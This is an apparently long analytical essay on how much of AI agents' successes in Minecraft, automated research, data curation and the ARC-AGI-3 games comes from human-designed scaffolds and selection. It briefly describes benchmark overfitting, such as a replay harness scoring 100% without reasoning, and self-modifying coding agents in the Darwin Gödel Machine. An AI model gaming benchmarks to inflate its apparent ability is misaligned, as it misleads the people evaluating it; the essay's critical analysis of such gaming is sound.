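To collect three oak logs, GPT-4 could call a supplied function by writing `mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 3)`. Existing code then found the trees, walked round obstacles, faced each block and dug it out. GPT-4 therefore had more help with movement than the models in either Pokémon stream. It still had to know that wood comes before stone and stone before iron, and to combine the functions correctly.

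Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, the number of items fell by 93%. A random order is an especially bad substitute, though, since the agent may be told to get a diamond before it has a pickaxe. Voyager also did better with GPT-4's choices than with a list of tasks that people had written, which is stronger evidence that the model contributed something the designers had not supplied. Removing the check on completed tasks cut the number of items by 73%, and replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing the programs cut it to less than a fifth.

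None of these ablations removed the functions for movement and mining, so Voyager's results are evidence of how well GPT-4 plans and writes code in Minecraft, but they don't show whether it could have collected a log with a mouse and keyboard.

DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. It received small images together with its inventory and health, and needed up to 100 million steps of practice, about 58 days of play at normal speed. Its designers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, made blocks break faster and turned crafting into single actions. The milestones broke the task into ordered steps, which Voyager had left to GPT-4. However, DreamerV3 learned the movements that Voyager's programmers had written themselves.

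In 2025 Hafner's team removed the shortcuts for digging and crafting. Dreamer 4 used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, learned entirely from recordings of human play, and obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. JARVIS-VLA, also from 2025, is a model that handles both language and images and was trained to play with mouse and keyboard. It follows instructions for more than 1,000 short tasks, such as mining a particular block or cooking food. Recordings of human players also gave it much of the skill that Voyager's designers had written as code. Its tasks are single steps of the kind that Voyager's functions handled, so success at them does not show that a language model could get from bare hands to a diamond without an interface like Voyager's.

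## What do people still decide in automated scientist systems?

Research has no preset objectives like the badges in Pokémon, which the game's designers chose and anyone can check. Someone has to choose a question, decide when an idea has failed, and judge whether the result is worth publishing. Since 2024, several companies have built systems that they say can do research with little human help. In every case, people still made some of these decisions, often before the run began or after it ended.

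### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Agent, released the first version of its AI Scientist in August 2024. It takes a language model through four stages:

1. Idea. The model proposes changes to an existing experiment, scores its own proposals for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers for similar work.
2. Experiment. A coding assistant edits the experiment's code, runs it, and tries again if it crashes.
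3. Write-up. The model fills in a paper section by section from its notes and plots, and looks up references.
4. Review. A model scores the paper using the guidelines that a large machine-learning conference gives its reviewers.

The existing experiment came from a code template that people had written. One template trained small language models, and another trained the kind of generator used for images, but on two-dimensional points. A third was for studying grokking, in which a neural network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Each template contained a working experiment, plotting code and the skeleton of a paper. By choosing a template, people chose the field, the data, the baseline and most of the measurements. The model's task was to find a variation worth trying and report what happened.

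The second version, from April 2025, starts from a short description of a topic instead of a code template, and the model writes the first program. The work has four phases: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations. In each phase, the system runs a tree search in which each node is a program with its results. The model repairs programs that crashed and extends those that ran. A model then picks the best program as the starting point for the next phase.

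In the second version, tree search replaced the templates of code that people had written for each field, but people still set the order of the phases, the size of the search and the topic. These choices would suit most machine-learning experiments, so the second version is closer to a general-purpose harness than the first. However, Sakana warns users of its code that the second version succeeds less often, and doesn't necessarily produce better papers than the first if a good template is available. This is Sakana's general impression, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the templates contributed to the first version's results.

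### How people chose the workshop papers

In 2025, Sakana tested the second version at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in a workshop on deep-learning ideas that fail in practice. The workshop's organisers and the conference's leaders agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones.

Sakana gave the system the workshop's broad topic. The system generated the hypotheses, code, figures and text, and people did not edit the manuscripts. Sakana's researchers then picked the three finished papers they judged best for quality and variety. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The successful paper reported that a method for helping networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked. Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

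The success rate of one in three applies only to the papers left after people removed those they considered weaker, not to everything the system wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system writes 30 papers and each has a one in ten chance of being good enough to be accepted. If people submitted three at random, there would be a 27% chance that at least one was good enough. If they could always recognise a good paper, selection would raise that chance to 96%, the probability that at least one of the 30 is good enough, without improving any of the papers.

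If Sakana's researchers had any ability to tell good papers from bad, the average unselected paper was worse than the three they sent, two of which failed. Even without selection, three papers would be too few to estimate a success rate, because one success in three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Sakana's staff also did part of a scientist's job when they selected papers. AlphaCode's scaffold could discard bad programs by running them on examples, but no script can test whether a paper is interesting, so the staff used their own knowledge of the field to judge.

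Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, raise a more general problem with such tests. Papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only those that reviewers accept. Sakana was open about its two failures. Reviews are also unreliable. NeurIPS, a large conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

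Workshops also accept a larger share of submissions than main conferences, and Sakana itself judged that none of its three papers would have met the standard of ICLR's main conference. The company Intology reported a paper by its system Zochi at a main conference, ACL 2025. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

### Google's AI co-scientist

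Google presented its AI co-scientist, which it built on Gemini 2.0, in February 2025 as a collaborator for scientists and not a replacement. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses. Several copies of Gemini with different prompts divide the work:

- A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
- A reflection agent checks them for errors and novelty.
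- A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists, and gives each one a rating like a chess player's.
- An evolution agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses.
- A proximity agent groups similar ones together.
- A meta-review agent collects criticisms that keep coming up and passes them to the other agents.

These roles would suit almost any science, so the scaffold contains little that could solve a particular problem. The model judges the tournament, as in NVIDIA's GenCluster. In a programming contest, hidden tests then show whether the model chose well, but Gemini's ratings show only which hypotheses it ranks highest, so somebody has to test them in a laboratory.

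Experts decided which suggestions to test. In one project to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, specialists reviewed the system's suggestions and picked five drugs. Three of these inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This success rate applies only to drugs that the system suggested and the specialists then chose. To measure the system's share, researchers would also need to test some suggestions that the specialists had rejected and some drugs that the specialists had chosen without the system.

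In another project, experts contributed mainly by posing the question. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. They asked how one family of these elements gets into so many different species. They had already found, but not yet published, that the shells pick up tails from various viruses and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The co-scientist ranked this hypothesis first after two days.

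The program could build on the group's own finding, published in 2023, that these elements use the tails of viruses. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the necessary pieces were already in print, but in different places. Combining them correctly is useful scientific work, and by his account his team had missed the connection for some time. But the group had done years of experiments before it could ask such a precise question. The researchers had therefore narrowed the problem before the program received it, as had the people who gave BACON its columns of distances and periods.

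### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its agents had needed much less direction. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a finding that the agents made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The finding concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read an RNA molecule and build the matching DNA.

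Anthropic's scientists chose this family of enzymes and gave the agents five examples, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). They asked the agents for "interesting new examples", Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports. Over 21 hours, 950 agents searched the data and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which the project then narrowed to 20.

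One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to a gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase from jumbo phages, which are large viruses that infect bacteria. In the Anthropic team's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the pattern as an array of units about 200 DNA letters long. They argue that conventional software would tend to miss such a pattern because people decide beforehand which features it should look for.

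If this account is complete, people supplied the subject and the examples, and the model supplied the observation. The prompt did not tell it to look for repeats. People ran the laboratory experiments and chose a subject in which a new find was likely to attract attention, since the gene-editing tool CRISPR also came from a system with repeated DNA. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and some outside scientists called the result early and incremental, according to a CNN report that Scripps News carried.

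Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published the work but had used Claude during much of it. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. His group had also shared its analysis of a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria. Anthropic's agents later used data from that experiment to show that the repeats produce RNA. Mestre fears that Anthropic trained later models on the material his group shared. Anthropic told reporters that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them.

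The dispute involves two claims. The first is Mestre's claim to priority, which has good support. Reporters from *The New York Times* reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed only the discovery of the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group found those repeats more than a year earlier.

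The second claim is that Claude's result depended on Mestre's work, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Mestre points out that the enzymes are rare, that their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, and that the agents found them very quickly. He also told *The New York Times* (in an article reprinted by *The Irish Times*) that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field does similar things. But Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That supports their account of how the agent noticed the pattern, but it would not rule out earlier training that made the agent more likely to flag these particular enzymes as interesting.

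Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group shared its findings. If that model also found the repeats, the shared drafts were not necessary for finding them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model may fail just because it is weaker.

If Anthropic's denial is accurate, Claude made an independent rediscovery. That would be almost as good evidence of the model's ability as a first discovery, although the scientific credit would belong partly or wholly to Mestre's group. If the denial is wrong, reading every line of the harness and the prompt would not reveal the human contribution, because it is in neither.

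### Two projects without selection

Kirgis's team designed a test that avoids both unreliable blind reviews and human selection of the best papers. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and had the original authors grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the examples it was given.

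Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They did this engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the harness. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

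Both authors said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches, so the failures had little to do with finding a first idea. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-call budget unspent.

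A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction, so a better reviewer would not have been enough.

The researchers wrote the questions, taking care not to hint at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. They told the agents to explore for a minimum time and to obtain reviews. After the original deadline, they allowed another 24 hours and then asked for a clearer rewrite. They didn't tell any agent how to answer its question in any of these steps.

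The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might have preferred their own methods. To check whether the harness caused the failures, Kirgis's team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all of them again. The results don't contradict Sakana's success, because the graders applied the standard of a leading conference, not a workshop. But they are better evidence of what these systems produce without selection, because nobody generated many papers and sent the graders only the best one.

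### Requiring an agent to use earlier methods

If agents settle too early on one approach, a scaffold might force them to try others. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested this with the benchmark Curation-Bench. In its main task, an agent chooses 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,298. The benchmark then trains a model that handles both images and text on these examples, the same way each time, and returns the model's average score on eight tests. The agent then revises its selection, for ten rounds in all.

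The untrained starting model scores 28.8, and training on the whole pool raises this to 37.1. Claude Code averaged 33.7 with an open prompt, which explains only the task and the tools. It recovered 4.9 of the possible 8.3 points, or 59%, using 1.5% of the examples. Much of that gain doesn't require careful selection, because 10,000 examples picked at random recover 37%. Published methods from human researchers recovered 39% to 58%, so the agent equalled the best of them.

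Most of the agent's rounds changed only the proportions of examples from different sources. In one session, it began by balancing the sources, tried favouring long answers once, and then spent the eight remaining rounds adjusting the mixture. Kang's team compared this open prompt with four scaffolds, two that offered optional advice and two that imposed a rule on every round.

| Instructions to the agent | Average score | Range | Rounds that tried a new kind of policy |
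|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 32.5 to 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7 to 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.4 to 33.7 | 38% |
| Must justify every change with evidence | 32.9 | 32.5 to 33.3 | 34% |
| Must cite and adapt a published method | 34.0 | 32.6 to 34.9 | 67% |

The run that reached 34.9 shows what the last rule did. The agent's first five adaptations of published methods all scored below a random selection. For its sixth, the agent computed the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts an example, for 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 with the highest loss. These scored 33.7. Three rounds later, it also removed the examples with the very highest loss, since these were likely to be faulty rather than difficult. That raised the score to 34.9, higher than two published methods had scored with ten times as many examples.

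Without the rule, an agent would have had good reason to return to adjusting proportions after five failures. The optional summaries also included published methods, but agents given those summaries rarely turned a new method into code. The rule made the agent persist, but the agent still had to pick the method, adapt it and notice the faulty examples.

Kang and colleagues say the agent composed the winning policy "without human design input". This is true of the particular combination, but human researchers had published the main idea in 2021, and other people made the agent look for ideas of that kind. The rule raised the mean by only 0.3 points, and one session under it scored just 32.6, so the best result is partly due to chance. (The figures for the open prompt are also inconsistent, because three sessions between 32.5 and 34.0 that include both extremes cannot average 33.7.) Requiring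 the agent to justify its changes lowered scores, so a stricter procedure does not always help.

Kang's team distinguishes open tasks from heavily scaffolded ones. In an open task, the agent has to discover which method to use, including whether to abandon its present approach. With a heavy scaffold, people have already made some of those decisions, so success shows that the agent can carry out and adapt a method. Both abilities are useful, but a score of 34.9 under the rule is not evidence that the agent would have thought of consulting the literature without it. The team therefore recommends reporting the scaffold's strength alongside the score.

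### The scaffold's share in Corral

In a much larger experiment, the scaffold had almost no effect. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used a framework called Corral to test three models in each of two scaffolds on tasks from eight areas of science. They did more than 25,000 runs in total. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating a material. In others, the agent has to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in an unknown liquid by adding reagents and watching what happens.

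The researchers estimated each model's reasoning ability in each area from separate test questions, then used a statistical model to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task environment and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The 1.5% measures the human share even less well than the coding benchmark figures do. Both scaffolds were generic loops that differed mainly in how the model writes its tool requests. Neither resembled the AI Scientist's tree search or the co-scientist's tournament. Corral also counts tools as part of the environment, although people built them and some perform much of the task.

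Even the instructions count partly as environment. In the easiest atomic force microscope tasks, the description sets all the scanning parameters. In the hardest, it states only the objective, and the agent must choose where to scan and derive a mathematical relationship. People have made more of the decisions in the easiest tasks, but Corral records this as a difference in scope. Scope also covers the number of metals in the liquid or the size of an electrical circuit, so the 30.1% doesn't measure human help either.

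Ríos-García's team also found that the agent gathered some evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the runs they analysed, and changed its belief after a refutation in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 25. These patterns appeared with all three models, but two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, were far behind the leading models of 2026.

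Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair this reasoning. They tested only two similar loops, which is too narrow a test for that conclusion, and in Curation-Bench a binding rule did change what the agent tried. Their best evidence comes from a different experiment, in which they started an agent partway through an earlier successful run. In machine-learning tasks with a known procedure, one or two correct steps raised the success rate. When identifying molecules or dissolved metals, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, which left them little to solve.

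## What do general-purpose harnesses and bespoke pipelines show about general agency?

General agency is the ability to choose the means to a goal, plan and correct course across unfamiliar tasks without guidance written for each one. The Corral agents that needed nearly a whole finished run to improve fell well short of it. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to test this ability. A player receives a small game with no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Developers have since run models on these games with almost no scaffold, with general memory settings, and with harnesses designed for the benchmark.

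### The games and their scoring

Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. In the game g50t, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to discover this, then plan routes so that the ghosts hold switches open.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The common claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people finished each one, not that a typical person finishes them all.

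ARC Prize Foundation scores each level by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the model takes, then squaring the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and a model that takes 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that finishes only the first three earns at most 6/15, or 40%.

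In official tests, the software stops a model at five times the human action count, so the model in this example would have run out of actions at 50 and scored zero. A forum user, momom2, objects that squaring punishes below-human performance for no reason. The foundation's reason is that without squaring, a model needing twice as many actions as people would get half marks. But squaring explains little of the first results. Even a model that barely finishes a level within the limit gets 4% for it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.5% overall, so it finished at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

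There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The official leaderboard originally excluded harnesses. The foundation gave every model the same short prompt, which told it to win and to reply with an action, and supplied no tools. It reasoned that developers can prepare a system for the benchmark in two ways without making it better at anything else.

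In task-specific overfitting, developers test their system on public games they already know. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. In domain-specific overfitting, developers prepare for this type of game, for example, by training a model on thousands of similar games or writing strategies for exploring coloured grids into the prompt.

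The replay harness shows that a system can score high on the public games without any problem-solving by a model, though this doesn't mean that other harnesses work like a replay. Hidden games completely prevent replays but protect less well against preparation for the format, so the foundation tried to give them different mechanics from the public games.

### The Duke harness test

The foundation also supports its policy with an experiment. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University built one that lets the model use Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, which would otherwise soon fill the prompt. The foundation ran the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another, BP35, it scored 0% with and without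 Duke's harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses' performance on seen games "does not translate to unseen environments".

The Decoder reported the result in the same terms, calling the first game known and the second unfamiliar. But TR87 was not among the three games, and the foundation's own paper says that the researchers had no access to the full public set at the time. Both games were therefore new to the builders, unless they had seen TR87 in some other way. (The paper does not explain how its variant differs from the public version.)

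On that account, the harness helped a great deal with one new game, TR87, and not at all with another. The gain on TR87 contradicts Noqta, a vendor's blog, which cites the test as evidence that gains from tuning a harness to particular tasks "do not generalise at all". The transfer is narrow because all these games share the same grid, controls and arrangement of levels.

Two games are too few to show how often the harness would transfer, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* offers a hint. It lists an agent by the same Duke researchers that searches game logs with Python. The entry is dated 13 March 2026, shortly before the launch, and gives a self-reported score of 50.2% on the 25 public games. Perfect scores on three games would add only 12 points, so at least 38 points came from the other 22. If the date is right, and if this is the harness the foundation tested, most of the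 score came from games the builders had not seen.

Later work also makes the failure on BP35 look less like a limit of the harness. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Duke team's next version, which logs every move and the resulting grid and gives the model coding tools to search the log. With Claude Fable 5, up to 2,000 actions per game and the better of two runs for many of the games, it scored 97.4% on the public set. Even with perfect scores on the other 24 games, it must have earned at least a third of the available points on BP35. That game alone cost $298 to run. By then the team had a stronger model and could study all 25 games, so this was not another blind test. But the result suggests that Opus 4.6 failed because BP35 was hard for it, not because searching a log helps only with the three original games.

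The new harness contains some knowledge of the benchmark. Its prompt, about 30 lines long, includes the tips that a rising score means a completed level, that most games limit the number of steps, and that connected shapes might be players, walls or goals. With GPT-5.5 and at most 500 actions per game, the harness averaged 41.2%, compared with 24.0% for the same coding agent without the log. Nobody has measured how much the tips added, but both versions received them, so the 17-point difference measures the effect of the log.

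Fox and colleagues also tried the log in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game in which death is permanent. GPT-5.6 played the same dungeon five times in a row. Its best score in those five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The researchers changed the scaffold for NetHack by rewriting the prompt and adding advice about food, prayer and shops. But the versions with and without the log again both had the advice, so the log was useful in two quite different kinds of game.

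### From no harness to two harnesses

Even the official tests needed software to show the model each grid and determine how much of the history to keep, and this software mattered a great deal.

At first, ARC Prize looked for the causes of failure in the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout, and how Opus 4.7 finished a level without understanding it and so learned nothing for the next one.

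In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* gave a different explanation. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the moves and brief notes. It also discarded the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

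Neither setting contains any information about the games, so part of the earlier failure must have come from the interface. The interface doesn't explain all of it, because even with both settings the model scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

By September, ARC Prize had begun to report two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which a model keeps only the visible notes it chooses to write. This is close to the original arrangement, whose prompt told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so the change from "no harness" seems to be largely one of name. The Provider Adapter harness was the real addition. It uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for GPT-6 Astra meant preserved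 reasoning and compaction. Astra's scores on the semi-private games include these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* comments that the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning setting. This is true of the scores, but the adapter let Astra reuse its own earlier work and supplied no part of any solution.

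In the Standard column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which this harness keeps. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may also have contributed.

TNW also points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a rise of 55 points without the adapter, so the improvement comes from the model, including whatever its developers did in training.

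According to Noqta, Chollet's rule prohibits harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and permits "general-purpose API settings available to all API users". The adapter complies, since OpenAI recommends the same settings to every developer who uses its models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only preserved reasoning and compaction. A better-founded complaint is that outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, so they can't check how Astra reached its answers.

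### High scores on the public games

Developers outside the big AI companies have mostly tested their harnesses on the public games. At the launch, the company Symbolica (2026) announced that its system had scored 36.08% with Opus 4.6 at a cost of $1,005, compared with 0.25% at $8,900 for the model alone. The system completed seven of the 25 games and 113 of their 182 levels. It uses one agent to direct four others, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which share a database of findings.

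In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv repeated the company's claim that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. The harness may combine a general design, since its division into roles would suit many problems, with prompts written for one benchmark.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, made a stronger claim in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The post reports that score for Claude Opus 5 and compares it with the model's official 30.16%. It doesn't name the set of games, but it mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. The official score comes from the semi-private games, so the difference of almost 70 points doesn't measure the harness's effect.

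The two sets may also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize called the public games materially easier in its April 2026 paper, but harder in its testing policy in late November. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper's description, since it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially.

Strands Agents also says it used the same minimal harness that developers use in production. The basic loop may well be the same, but the published code gives the model tools named after PRO-LONG and uses the same kind of log and action files as PRO-LONG. The memory design therefore came from researchers who had developed it on these games.

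By the end of July, three other systems on the community leaderboard had reported scores between 99% and 100% on the public games. As of late November, the leaderboard showed no later ARC-AGI-3 entries. Scores that high no longer distinguish a good general method from one that fits these 25 games, and a replay of human moves would score just as high.

The annual contest is more informative because it uses the fully private games. ARC Prize gave its first mid-contest prize to Tufa Labs for "The Duck", in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize compares this design to the Duke harness. The first place is further evidence that letting a model write code about its own moves helps with games the builders have never seen, though it doesn't show how well the system played.

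### From a score to a claim about agency

Symbolica's designers divided the work into exploring, forming theories, testing them and then solving the level. Their result shows that Opus 4.6 could do each of these jobs well enough to finish 113 levels, but not that it would have divided the work this way by itself. Success with any bespoke pipeline is likewise evidence that the model can do the steps, while the choice of steps is the designers' contribution.

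A defender of such pipelines can reply that the model still makes most of the decisions within the steps. Nobody told Symbolica's Explorer what to try in a particular game, or its Theorist what the rules were, and working out unknown rules is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. The smuggled-intelligence objection therefore applies to how the work was organised, and much less to what the system discovered.

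Designers may also have supplied steps that the model could have chosen anyway. WorldModeler, another harness for these games, has a prompt of about 600 lines with instructions to write and maintain a simulator of each game. GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with it. The Duke team's 30-line prompt has no instruction to write a simulator, yet GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with it. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 still wrote a simulator, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs. WorldModeler's result alone could not have shown whether the instructions were necessary.

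Failure without a scaffold is harder to interpret. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, it might have been unable to learn the games, or unable to keep what it had learned. OpenAI tested this by adding help that contained no information about the games. The score rose, so the interface was part of the problem. Had it stayed the same, the model might have lacked the ability, or the help might have been the wrong kind. OpenClaw, the general-purpose harness from Kirgis's research experiment, scored only 5.2% on the public set, even though ARC Prize had given it memory and coding tools for these games. Other harnesses with similar tools scored several times as much, though they used various models.

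ARC Prize has a serious answer to OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol was told in the official prompt that its reply would carry over and could have preserved its plans by writing them down. Acting competently over a long period includes deciding what will be worth remembering, so a model that does this badly lacks some general agency. Astra was much better at it. In the Standard harness, it took notes on positions, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game.

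The comparison with people, however, supports OpenAI's position. Human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next without writing them down. A person who forgot everything except their last few spoken sentences would probably play these games badly too, and nobody would conclude that the person could not reason. The Standard harness is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can manage with very little support, but the Provider Adapter more closely matches the conditions under which people set the baseline and also resembles the way companies deploy these models.

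Astra's 99.9% is the strongest evidence of general agency among these results. One harness with no game-specific instructions worked on 55 hidden games, which required exploring, finding goals and planning as well as carrying out moves. Running at maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

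The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, which is the domain-specific overfitting that ARC Prize set out to prevent. OpenAI was studying the benchmark, since it published its analysis of the harness about five weeks before Astra's release. That isn't evidence that it trained on similar games, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

A model with such training would still have had to discover the rules of each hidden game. ARC Prize tried to keep the games distinct by looking for pairs that one program could solve with less than half the code of two separate solutions. The human testers had also had a lifetime to play other games. These are good reasons to credit Astra with learning new grid games quickly, whatever its training included, but not to expect the same success at tasks with a different structure. ARC Prize says it is not claiming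 that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems.

Results on other tasks are mixed. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots and beaten the card game Slay the Spire through Codex. These successes are evidence about the model's range, but they came in different harnesses and so don't test one scaffold across tasks. Kirgis's research agents, which settled too early on weak ideas, used an older model than Astra. Running Astra on the same kind of research question, with the adapter's settings unchanged, would test general agency better than another set of grid games.

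## Does the objection fail if an AI designs the scaffold?

Symbolica's designers decided that four agents would explore each game, form theories, test them and solve the level. The simplest reply to the smuggled-intelligence objection is that when an AI decides how to divide the task and writes the prompts and control flow, any problem-solving in them belongs to the AI rather than to people. Several research groups have built systems that write scaffolds, and their papers describe what people still supplied.

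### How a program searches for a scaffold

In 2024, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced Automated Design of Agentic Systems, in which one language model, the meta agent, writes other agents as computer code. The search works as a loop:

1. The meta agent reads the earlier designs and their scores, and proposes a new scaffold.
2. The software runs this scaffold on a set of tasks.
3. A scoring program marks the answers.
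4. The design goes into an archive with its score.
5. The meta agent revises its ideas in the light of the archive and proposes another.

For the college's exam timetable, the first proposal might be to sample five timetables and keep the one with the fewest clashes. The second might be to have the model repair the clashes in a single timetable. If repair scores higher, later proposals can build on it, and nobody at the college needs to know why it works.

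The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine applied the loop to the designer. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The language model inside the agent stays the same, but a better coding agent may also be better at modifying its own code. The archive also keeps some weaker agents, because a later improvement may start from one of them.

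These searches were expensive. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the cost of designing one agent for ARC puzzles with the 2024 system at about $500, even with only 20 tasks. They attribute the cost to that system's reliance on scores, which show that a scaffold failed but not why. Their own system, also called ReCreate, lets the designing model read the full record of each attempt.

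### Which model deserves the credit?

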